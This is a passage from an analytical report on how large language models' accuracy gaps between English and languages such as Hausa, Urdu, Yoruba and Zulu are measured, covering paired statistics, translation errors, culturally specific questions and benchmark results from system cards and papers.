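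When accuracy is near 100%, the ratio of error rates depends on a handful of questions. If o1-preview had scored 99.0% in English, which on a 500-question test means two or three more mistakes, the ratio would have been 7.6 instead of 15.2. The gap would have fallen only from 7.1 to 6.6 percentage points. A report that gives both accuracies lets readers calculate either measure.

Adjusting for chance divides the point gap by 1 − c, where c is the accuracy expected from guessing, and leaves the ratio of error rates unchanged. It changes the ratio to English accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On the same four-option science questions, GPT-4 scored 94.9% in English and 24.6% in Hausa, so its unadjusted Hausa accuracy was about a quarter of its English accuracy. Guessing would score about 25%, so its chance-adjusted accuracy in Hausa is about −0.5%, which means it showed no usable knowledge in Hausa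 on this test.

Averaging over languages also hides differences between them. The o1-preview model had a mean score of 92.4%, but it scored 96.4% in Swahili and 90.8% in Hausa, so its gap was 3.1 points in Swahili and 8.7 points in Hausa.

### Ceilings and floors

An easy test makes gaps look small. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so once a model is close to that in English, further progress shows up mostly in the other language. Suppose one model scores 99% in English and 90% in Hausa, and its successor scores 99.5% and 96%. The gap falls from 9 points to 3.5, but the successor still makes eight times as many errors in Hausa as in English, compared with ten times before. It may also have improved a great deal in English on harder questions that the test doesn't contain.

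The second half of Uhura, which uses TruthfulQA, suggests that an easy test can understate the gap between languages. On TruthfulQA, o1-preview scored 82.5% in English and averaged 69.3% in the same six languages. That gap of 13.2 points is nearly twice its gap on the school science questions. TruthfulQA is harder, but it also has many questions about American and British life, so difficulty may not explain all of the increase.

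Very hard questions also make gaps smaller. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the small model Llama 3.1-8B scored 53.8% in English and 37.5% in the original languages on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics, a gap of 16.3 points. On questions that depend on local knowledge, it scored 35.4% and 29.5%, a gap of only 5.9 points. All the questions have four options, so a score of 35.4% has little room to fall before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. After adjustment for chance, Llama kept 43% of its English accuracy on both kinds of question, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that language mattered less for local knowledge.

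### Telling a gap from chance

A 5-point accuracy gap between languages on one set of questions could shrink or disappear on another. A parallel test asks the same questions in each language, so the statistical analysis should compare the results question by question.

In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions in English and in Hausa:

| | Right in Hausa | Wrong in Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
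| Right in English | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong in English | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

The 360 questions that the model gets right both times and the 85 that it gets wrong both times cancel out. Only the 55 on which the languages disagree affect the gap:

- Gap: (40 − 15) / 500 = 5 points
- Standard error: √(40 + 15 − (40 − 15)² / 500) / 500 = 1.47 points
- 95% interval: 5 ± 1.96 × 1.47, or about 2.1 to 7.9 points

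Another 500 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different gap, so the interval shows the range of gaps compatible with the result. Here it excludes zero. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, also gives evidence of a gap. If the language made no difference, each of the 55 questions answered correctly in only one language would be equally likely to be correct in either one, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about one time in a thousand.

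Someone who knew only the two totals, 80% and 75%, would have to treat them as scores on unrelated questions. The interval would then run from −0.2 to 10.2 points, and because it includes zero, the same data would seem to leave open whether there was a gap. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the result for every question along with the averages. *INCLUDE-2.0* classifies answers as right in both languages, right in only one, or wrong in both, which is the same table with different labels.

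Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side, at the same rate of disagreement, would take about 1,000 questions. Readers should also check whether a published margin is one standard error or a 95% interval. Shafique and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B solved 80.8% of 250 UrduBench mathematics problems, plus or minus 2.5. That margin matches one standard error, and the 95% interval is almost twice as wide, from about 76% to 86%. In a study of twenty languages, one on average will show a statistically significant gap at the 95% level even if no real gaps exist.

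The model may also give different answers to the same question by chance. Researchers can reduce the effect of this variation by asking every question several times in both languages. For each question, they take the share of runs that were right in English and subtract the share that were right in Hausa. The gap is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. With a single run, each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and the calculation gives the same result as above. Extra runs make the score on these particular questions more precise, but only extra questions reduce the uncertainty over whether the set is typical, so ten runs of 500 questions are not equivalent to one run of 5,000.

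The wording of the prompt can matter far more than repeated runs. Bayes and colleagues tried five English wordings of the instructions around each translated question. GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.55 to 1.43 points depending on the language. On the science questions in Northern Sotho, o1-mini's standard deviation was 16.54 points, perhaps because some wordings produced answers that the marking program could not read. A study with a single wording could have put that model's gap 15 points too high or too low. The safest course is to choose several wordings before the test, use all of them in both languages, and report the spread as well as the mean. If researchers instead refine the prompt until it works well in English and then translate the questions, they give English an advantage.

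The order of the answer options needs the same care. Some models tend to pick particular letters, so reordering the options can change a score for reasons unrelated to language. In one example from Bayes and colleagues, about whether a dream of success comes true, the right answer is D in English and C in Amharic.

### How much of a gap comes from translation

A bad translation pushes the score in the same direction on every run, so none of these statistics can detect it. Translation can also spoil a multiple-choice question even when every word is right. One English question in UrduBench begins "The sun is responsible for", and each option completes the sentence. When a program translated the options separately, they became independent Urdu sentences that no longer fitted the question, such as one saying that children are growing up and growing old. Shafique and colleagues avoided this by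 translating the question and its options as one text and splitting them afterwards.

The most direct measurement of how translation errors affect the gap comes from a small test in *LAG-MMLU*. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) translated 112 randomly chosen MMLU questions into Latvian with a free translation service, then had a fluent speaker correct the translations. Six models averaged 83.6% in English, 71.3% on the uncorrected translations and 74.3% on the corrected ones. Correction therefore removed 3 of the 12.3 points, about a quarter of the apparent gap.

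The improvement was not statistically significant, and Mistral Large 2 did slightly worse on the corrected questions. But Etori and colleagues used a significance test designed for separate samples, even though both versions contained the same 112 questions, so they may have missed a real effect. Latvian is also a fairly easy case for translation software. For Giriama, a Kenyan language with about 700,000 speakers, translation services repeatedly misidentified the text as Swahili, and researchers had to have everything translated by hand.

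In Global-MMLU, reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked. Many of these edits only made a sentence more fluent, so this figure is not an error rate. Professionals changed 38.5% of the samples and volunteers changed 17.7%. This difference is probably due more to the time they could spare than to the quality of the translations.

Better translation doesn't always shrink the gap. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same culturally sensitive questions. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine translations, but did not test this. Machine translations may also stay closer to English wording, which would help a model that works best in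 English. An unedited machine translation, such as the Hausa part of Global-MMLU, can therefore understate a gap as well as overstate it.

A rough calculation shows how bad a translation would have to be to account for the whole gap. Suppose a fraction f of the translated questions is so faulty that the model can only guess, and it does as well as in English on the rest. The translation alone then creates a gap of f × (E − c), where E is the model's accuracy in English and c is the accuracy expected from guessing.

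For translation errors to explain all of o1-preview's 7.1-point gap, f would have to be 7.1 / (99.5 − 25), or 9.5%. Bayes and colleagues give no error rate for their translations, but they acknowledge that errors remain. One spoiled question in ten is possible for technical vocabulary in languages that rarely use it, so translation errors could account for a good part of that gap. For them to explain Qwen2.5-72B's 30.2-point gap in Swahili, half of all the questions would have to be unusable.

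A second model, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 68.8% in English and 52.1% in Swahili on the same MMLU-ProX questions. Even if faulty questions caused all of this 16.7-point gap, f would be 28%, and the same faults would account for about 17 points of Qwen's 30-point gap. At least 13 points must therefore come from Qwen itself, assuming that a faulty question reduces both models to guessing.

The calculation also shows why translation quality matters more as models improve. A model that scores 95% in English and is equally capable in Hausa would show a gap of 2.8 points on a four-option test if 4% of the Hausa questions were unusable. An error of that size would be easy to miss in a gap of 30 points, but it may account for most of the gap measured for a strong current model.

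### Questions about American life

One of the 112 questions that Etori and colleagues drew asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to the nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", which rhymes with "two" in English, but the rhyme is lost in Latvian and Giriama. Uhura's translators flagged a question about which resource Nevada has led the United States in producing since 1961 (the answer is gold) and another about what happens if you fly the US flag at night (the answer is nothing).

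Singh and colleagues had at least three people review each of 2,850 MMLU questions. The reviewers judged by majority vote that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and of those tied to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

Unlike a faulty translation, a question about American law is the same question in English and Hausa, so subtracting one score from the other is still valid. The result is the gap on a subject that English text covers in depth and few Hausa speakers ask about. One would expect such questions to widen the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might assume from the 28% figure. Singh and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy among low-resource languages averaged 6.78 points on the culturally sensitive questions and 6.37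 on the others, so removing the culturally sensitive questions hardly reduces the differences between languages. However, these figures measure the spread between languages rather than the distance from English, and the second group of questions contains far more science and medicine.

Questions that depend on local knowledge can reverse the sign of the gap. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, where the questions were written in the original language and then translated into English, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a gap of −5.6 points on questions whose answers are the same everywhere and −11.9 on questions that depend on local knowledge. The corresponding gaps were −1.0 and −6.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, and −2.7 and −9.1 for GPT-5.5. Local subject matter shifted the gap by 5 to 6.5 points in favour of the original language in all three models. The categories are approximate, because GPT-5.5 assigned them and its labels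 matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

The gap is negative even for subjects like mathematics, where local knowledge cannot explain it. GPT-5.5 may have introduced mistakes when it translated the questions into English, or the models' training data may have included some of the exams in their original language. As with the English translations in *CulturALL*, a higher score in the original language does not by itself show that a model works better in that language.

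### Checking and re-scoring a translated test

When Peter and colleagues corrected translated mathematics problems and standardised how they read the answers, most of the apparent gap disappeared. Anyone with a bilingual reviewer can make the same kind of check, without examining every question in equal depth.

Back-translation is an easy first check. A system, preferably not the one that made the translation, translates the Hausa questions back into English, and the researcher compares the result with the original. This reveals lost negations, changed numbers, and options that have become identical, but it can also miss many errors. A clumsy word-for-word Hausa sentence may come back as perfect English because the second translation reverses the mistake, and the mismatched Urdu options about the sun might look acceptable when translated back.

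A bilingual reviewer therefore has to read the questions. Ideally, the reviewer first answers the Hausa version without seeing the English or knowing what the model chose. The reviewer then compares the two versions and records whether the meaning is the same, whether exactly one option is correct, and whether Hausa speakers would recognise the technical terms. Having a second reviewer check part of the sample shows how much these judgements depend on the reviewer.

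The reviewer should check all the questions, or random samples from each of the four groups in the paired table. Faults are most likely among the questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Hausa, but if the reviewer checks only those, every correction will tend to shrink the gap. The reviewer would also miss faulty translations that give the answer away, which are among the questions that the model got right in Hausa. If the answer key itself is wrong, the correction has to apply to both languages.

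The researcher then runs the model again on the corrected questions and recalculates the gap. In the invented example, suppose reviewers check all 500 Hausa questions, and with the corrected versions the model gets 8 more right, all of which it had already answered correctly in English. The number right only in English drops from 40 to 32, and the number right only in Hausa stays at 15. The gap is now 17 / 500, or 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 6.1. Faulty translation accounted for 1.6 of the original 5 points. The researcher has to remove questions that no one can repair, such as the rhyme about Columbus, from both versions, and should report how many were removed and what the gap was before.

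## How large the gap is in Hausa, Urdu and other languages

The language gap has shrunk quickly in the strongest models. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 61 points lower in Hausa than in English on school science questions. In February 2026, on a broader test, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 6 points lower. The gap is still large in many weaker models. One open model answers 83% of medical questions correctly in English but only 28% in Zulu.

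### Hausa from GPT-3.5 to early 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a report on that model's abilities and risks, gives Hausa scores for four of the company's models, none of them a reasoning model. OpenAI worked with the researchers who later published Uhura, and it used the same two tests as Uhura, the ARC-Easy science questions (523 in English, 475 in Hausa) and TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions (809 in English, 808 in Hausa). The prompts contained no worked examples.

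| Model | Science: English | Science: Hausa | Gap | Misconceptions: English | Misconceptions: Hausa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 26.1% | 54.2 | 53.6% | 29.1% | 24.5 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 28.8% | 60.9 | 81.3% | 37.6% | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9% | 58.5% | 35.4 | 66.5% | 42.1% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 75.4% | 19.4 | 81.4% | 59.2% | 22.2 |

Scores on the Hausa science questions rose from 26.1% to 75.4%. The text of the card gives the rise as 6.1% to 71.4%, but those are the Amharic scores, copied from the neighbouring column.

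GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the science questions in Hausa. The gap between English and Hausa was wider for GPT-4 only because it did better in English. GPT-4o scored 47 points higher than GPT-4 in Hausa and 5 points higher in English. On the misconceptions test, GPT-4o scored twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo in Hausa, but its English score rose by nearly as many points, so the gap barely shrank.

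These gaps are approximate, partly because the English science set has 48 more questions than the Hausa one. If the Hausa questions are a subset of the English ones, GPT-4o's gap on the shared questions could be from 18.9 to 24.6 points, depending on how many of its 27 English errors were on the 48 extra questions. The gap also depends on the prompt and model version. When Bayes and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same science test for Uhura, they found a gap of 70 points, 9 more than OpenAI did.

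GPT-4o's science gap was 8 points in Swahili, 23 in Amharic, 25 in Northern Sotho and 29 in Yoruba, so Hausa was near the middle of the five African languages. Later in 2024, the reasoning model o1-preview had a smaller Hausa gap on these questions, at 8.7 points.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) reports a larger set of Hausa results. Anthropic ran five models on Global-MMLU, with about 14,000 questions per language, and all five could reason before answering.

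| Model | English | Hausa | Gap in Hausa | Largest gap in any language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 88.8% | 5.6 | 8.2 (Yoruba) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1% | 86.7% | 6.4 | 10.7 (Yoruba) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 84.1% | 8.8 | 16.2 (Igbo) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 85.0% | 8.9 | 13.2 (Igbo) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 78.8% | 14.3 | 19.9 (Yoruba) |

Although Anthropic ran the test, its models did worse than its competitors'. The models' settings differed. The two Claude 4.6 models reasoned at maximum effort, the Google and OpenAI models used their default settings, and Sonnet 4.5 was limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. That limit might explain some of Sonnet 4.5's larger gap, but probably not much, since the model typically used only 437 tokens on a sample of English questions.

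With reasoning switched off, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower overall on this test. Anthropic does not break that loss down by language, so it is unclear whether reasoning narrows the gap or raises scores in every language by a similar amount. The length of the reasoning does not explain the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 Pro used the fewest reasoning tokens, typically 127 on the sample of English questions, and still had a smaller Hausa gap than any Claude model.

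Global-MMLU's Hausa questions are unedited machine translations, so translation errors may account for part of every gap in the table. Gemini 3 Pro's gap of only 5.6 points limits how large that part can be. Faulty translation could explain that whole gap if about 8% of the questions were unusable (5.6 / (94.4 − 25)). The same questions would lower Sonnet 4.5's score by about 5.5 points, leaving nearly 9 points of its 14.3-point gap unexplained. For Sonnet 4.6, about 3 points would remain.

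### Urdu in 2024 and 2025

In one 2024 comparison, even the best model scored more than 20 points lower in Urdu than in English. Dey, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in English, Hindi, Bangla and Urdu. Their paper shares its title, *Better to Ask in English*, with the health study by Jin and colleagues. Their main test was XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It has about 5,000 sentence pairs per language, and guessing would score 33%. The whole prompt was in the language being tested, except for the three labels, which were in English. The researchers told the models to give only the label, so the models did not write out any reasoning.

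| Model | English | Hindi | Bangla | Urdu | Gap in Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.7% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 21.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 73.7% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 49.8% | 24.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7% | 36.3% | 35.5% | 36.4% | 29.3 |

(The differences quoted in the paper's text vary slightly from these because most of them use F1, a measure that averages performance over the three labels.)

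GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did worse in Urdu than in Hindi, even though the two languages are very similar when spoken. Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, did little better than guessing in all three South Asian languages.

Gemini Pro's Urdu score depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. A native speaker had written the Urdu instructions for the results above. When the researchers replaced them with a machine translation of the Bangla instructions, Gemini's Urdu accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.0%. It still scored 73.7% with the English version of those instructions, so the gap between English and Urdu fell from 24 points to under 15. GPT-4's Urdu score stayed between 65% and 67% whichever version it received.

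The results were very different on the second test, SIB-200, in which a model sorts 204 sentences into seven topics, such as health, sport and travel. GPT-4 scored 86.3% in English and 86.8% in Urdu, a difference of one sentence. The gap probably disappeared because the task is easier. A model can recognise a sentence about football from one or two words, but in the first test it has to understand most of both sentences to tell whether one contradicts the other. Dey and colleagues suggest instead that the small size of the test made the languages more equal, but a small sample would make a gap harder to measure rather than reduce it. Llama 2 did poorly in Urdu even on this easier task, scoring 19.9% against 59.0% in English.

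A year later the gap was smaller for most models, though on a different kind of question. *PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) adapted an American test of social bias to Pakistan. Each item describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks a question with three options, one of which is "unknown". The passage contains the answer in half of the conditions. In the rest, "unknown" is correct, and a model that relies on a stereotype gets the question wrong. The test has 17,180 question-and-answer pairs in English and Urdu, and Google Translate produced the Urdu. In May 2025, six models took the test, answering with only a single letter. Each answered every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and the majority answer counted.

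| Model | English | Urdu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 75% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82% | 75% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 80% | 72% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 67% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 88% | 69% | 19 |

Hashmat and colleagues state that the gaps range from 7 to 17 points, but the gaps between their scores range from 3 to 19. DeepSeek-V3, which they single out for its large gap, scored 85% and 67%, a difference of 18 points.

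A program generated all 17,180 pairs from 214 templates, so the sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Eighty-six of the templates are new and concern matters specific to Pakistan, such as sect and region. On the new templates, GPT-4.1 did better in Urdu (62%) than in English (49%). But 11 of them test levels of formality that English lacks, and their "English" version is Urdu in Latin letters, so the comparison isn't purely between English and Urdu.

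Many of the errors seem to come from guessing when the passage doesn't contain the answer. In Urdu, GPT-4.1 Mini got 64% of these questions right, compared with 87% when the passage did contain the answer. *PakBBQ* therefore measures both comprehension and caution, and its gaps don't show that models know less in Urdu.

### The strongest models in late 2026

In November 2026, the most detailed table of current scores by language was on Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*. It gives each model's Global-MMLU score in 15 languages as a percentage of that model's English score. All four models reasoned at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest of the four.

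| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

These are ratios, not accuracies. If Fable 5.2 scores around 95% in English, it scores about 93.6% in Yoruba, a gap of 1.4 points. If Haiku 5.5 scores 90% in English, its ratio of 87.0% means a gap of nearly 12 points. Both English scores are assumptions, since the page does not give them.

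Fable 5.2's gap is small enough that the scoring method could change it substantially. Anthropic leaves out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. In the worst case, 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones would be left out. Counting those omitted questions as errors would lower the Yoruba ratio from 98.5% to 96.8%, roughly doubling the gap.

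The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 instead reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across all 42 languages of Global-MMLU, including English, from a single run at maximum effort. Fable 5 averaged 93.6%, Opus 5 92.5% and Sonnet 5 89.0%. Fable 5.1's average is slightly higher than the best English score of any Claude model in the February card. But scoring 10 points lower in Hausa than in every other language would reduce a model's average by only about a quarter of a point.

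### Comparing one year with the next

Anthropic published a similar table of percentages in 2025, but it measured something different from the new one, so comparing the two is not a reliable way to measure improvement. In the 2025 table, Claude Opus 4 reached 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 46.1%. The new figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are 96.3% and 87.0%.

Anthropic changed both the test and the reasoning settings between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it used MMLU questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, and in 2026 it used Global-MMLU, whose translation quality varies by language. Anthropic labeled the 2025 scores only as "chain-of-thought" results, meaning that the models wrote out steps before answering, while the 2026 models reasoned at maximum effort. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from a better command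 of Yoruba.

For Yoruba and Swahili, the change of test probably matters less than the change of settings. Global-MMLU's questions in both languages come from professional translations released by OpenAI, and Anthropic appears to have used the same translations in 2025.

The February 2026 card is a fairer starting point because its scores come from Global-MMLU and, for the Claude 4.6 models, from the same maximum-effort setting. Dividing its Yoruba scores by its English scores gives percentages that can be compared with the November table.

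| Model line | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Yoruba | 86.6% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet, Yoruba | 86.4% | 93.6% |
| Opus, Swahili | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| Sonnet, Swahili | 93.6% | 96.9% |

The gap between the Opus models' accuracy in English and in Yoruba shrank by almost three-quarters in nine months. Haiku 5.5 now keeps as much of its English accuracy in Yoruba as Opus 4.6, a much larger model, did in February.

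Neither Hausa nor Urdu appears in the November table, but the February results allow a rough estimate for Hausa. All five models scored higher in Hausa than in Yoruba and lower than in Swahili. If that order still holds, Fable 5.2's Hausa score is between 98.5% and 99.2% of its English score, and Haiku 5.5's is between 87% and 94%. Afolabi and colleagues found small gaps for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on British and American questions in Nigerian languages, which is consistent with this estimate.

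The gap in Urdu is harder to estimate because Global-MMLU does not include the language. *INCLUDE* does, but Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 gives only an average of 90.5% across all 44 languages. *UrduMMLU* shows that Gemini-3.5-Flash can correctly answer about 90% of Pakistani school questions, but it has no English version for comparison. The Hindi scores suggest that the best models now score at most a few points lower in Urdu than in English. This may not hold for smaller models, since GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did noticeably worse in Urdu than in Hindi.

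### Medical questions in nine languages

An independent test from August 2026 confirms that the leading models have small gaps and shows how far behind other models are. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 English medical questions and had two bilingual medical experts check every translation into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. In each language, 14 models answered the 600 questions that have a fixed answer. The other 400 require free-text answers.

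The paper's headline figure is the average score in six higher-resource languages, including English, minus the average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was between 1.9 and 5.5 points for the five proprietary models, and 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode on.

Qwen3's average combines three very different results for individual languages. The table below averages scores across the four multiple-choice sets in *HealMed*. Judging by the scores, each set has 75 questions.

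| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.3% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.7% | 88.0% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 83.3% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 83.0% | 66.3% | 27.7% |
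| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 64.7% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 59.7% | 34.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.3% | 67.0% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.0% | 73.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 39.0% | 15.7% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B has practically no gap in Thai, a gap of 17 points in Swahili and a gap of almost 56 points in Zulu.

For the best models, the language of the question often made no measurable difference. GPT-5.4 scored the same in Swahili as in English. Four of the five proprietary models, including o4-mini, which is not in the table, did slightly better in Spanish than in English, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. With 300 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Zulu was the exception, with all five proprietary models scoring between 5 and 15 points lower than in English.

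Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B in every language. It narrowed the gap from 30 points to 17 in Swahili, but only from 60 to 56 in Zulu.

The lowest scores probably reflect invalid answers as well as gaps in medical knowledge. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B scored 5.3% in Zulu on the questions taken from MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%. On another set it got one question right out of 75. A model that picked an option at random each time would have done better, so many of the replies must have contained no readable answer. Chen and colleagues limited replies to 32 tokens, which would cut off a reply that began with an introductory sentence. The more invalid answers there were, the more these scores exaggerate the Zulu gap, as with the weak models in *UrduMMLU*.

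*HealMed* also includes the original machine translations, so the researchers could compare scores before and after the experts' corrections. After adjusting for changes in the English scores, they found that accuracy rose or fell by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, and concluded that translation quality materially affects the results. But the experts had changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, which seems too few to move scores by almost 6 points. Much of the shift is probably due to chance. Each model answered each question only once, most at a setting that makes replies vary between runs, and averaging the sizes of the changes regardless of direction counts random variation as an effect.

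### What the gap depends on

The label "low-resource" predicts the gap only loosely. In the February results, Anthropic sorted the languages other than English into three groups. Sonnet 4.6's average gap was 1.9 points in the high-resource group, 2.7 in the middle group and 9.1 in the low-resource group. Within the low-resource group, the gap ranged from 3.8 points in Nepali to 16.2 in Igbo. All five languages with a gap above 10 points (Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali) are African, but the gap was only about 6 points in Swahili and Amharic, which are also African. *HealMed* counts Thai as lower-resource, yet the 14 models it tested lost an average of around 6 points of accuracy in Thai, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese, compared with 15 in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

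Progress can also be uneven across languages. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose by 7 points in Yoruba but fell by 1 point in Igbo. Someone who needs a model for Igbo therefore can't rely on gains in neighbouring Yoruba.

Larger models usually have smaller gaps than smaller ones from the same developer. This holds across Anthropic's November table, and size matters more in languages where the models score lower. Haiku 5.5's relative accuracy is less than 2 percentage points below Fable 5.2's in Spanish, but 11.5 points below it in Yoruba. In Urdu, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash has a gap of 3 points and the smaller Flash-Lite has a gap of 19. However, size made almost no difference among the three GPT-4.1 models, whose Urdu gaps were 7, 7 and 8 points.

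Model size is a poor predictor of the gap when the models come from different developers. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-3-27B has 27 billion. Qwen scored almost 8 points higher on the English medical questions, but its score fell by 36 points in Swahili, while Gemma's fell by 9. Specialised training did not eliminate the gap either. The three models in *HealMed* adapted for medicine lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points on the paper's measure.

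English accuracy therefore does little to predict accuracy in another language. In Anthropic's February comparison, the five models were within 1.5 points of one another in English but spread over 10 points in Hausa. The weakest model in Hausa was tied for third in English, so a buyer who compared only English accuracy would have had no reason to avoid it.

The size of the gap can depend as much on the task as on the model. GPT-4 had a gap of almost 22 points in Urdu when it compared sentences and none when it identified topics. The apparent gap can also reverse if the questions are different in each language. On *MILU*, the native benchmark of Indian exams, all five models in the February card scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher in Hindi than in English. Anthropic treats the difference between these scores as a language gap, but the Hindi exams may be a little easier.

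In the free-text part of *HealMed*, where models write answers instead of choosing them, a judge model rated replies from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, but all eight open and medical models did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models tested, 64% of the Zulu replies had problems with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages in a confusing way. These are ratings rather than accuracy scores, and the researchers compared the judge with human experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The judge and the experts barely agreed in Japanese, and nobody has made the same comparison for the Swahili and Zulu ratings.

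## Testing the explanation from training-data share

The usual explanation for the language gap is that a model is less accurate in some languages because it was trained on less text in them. The World Bank treats this as close to self-evident. If it is right, accuracy should rise with the amount of text across languages, adding text in a language should improve the model in that language, and models should be most accurate in English. The first two predictions hold up fairly well, although extra text brings sharply diminishing returns. However, models are often more accurate in another language than in English.

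### How much text each language has

A language's training share is the fraction of a model's training text in that language. Few developers publish training shares, so researchers usually use the language's share of Common Crawl instead, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in large training sets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares these Common Crawl shares with each language's share of the world's speakers.

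| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

South Asian languages have even less text per speaker. Hindi makes up 0.2% of the archive and Malayalam 0.017%, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of Indian-language web pages. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) puts the combined share of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati at about 0.5%.

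These figures count pages, which vary in length, so they are only a rough guide to the number of tokens. They also depend on Common Crawl's automatic language detection program, which recognises 160 languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that the program probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Counting websites instead of pages also gives different numbers. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English had 49.6% of websites in July 2026 but 40.6% of pages.

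The best figure for Urdu comes from *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of web text in languages other than English. It contains 2.7 billion words of Urdu in 4.8 million documents, about 0.1% of the total. Lithuanian, with roughly 3 million speakers, has 9.1 billion words. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, so Hausa's share must also be a small fraction of one percent. Among African languages, Moroccan Arabic has the most documents, Afrikaans is second and Swahili is fourth.

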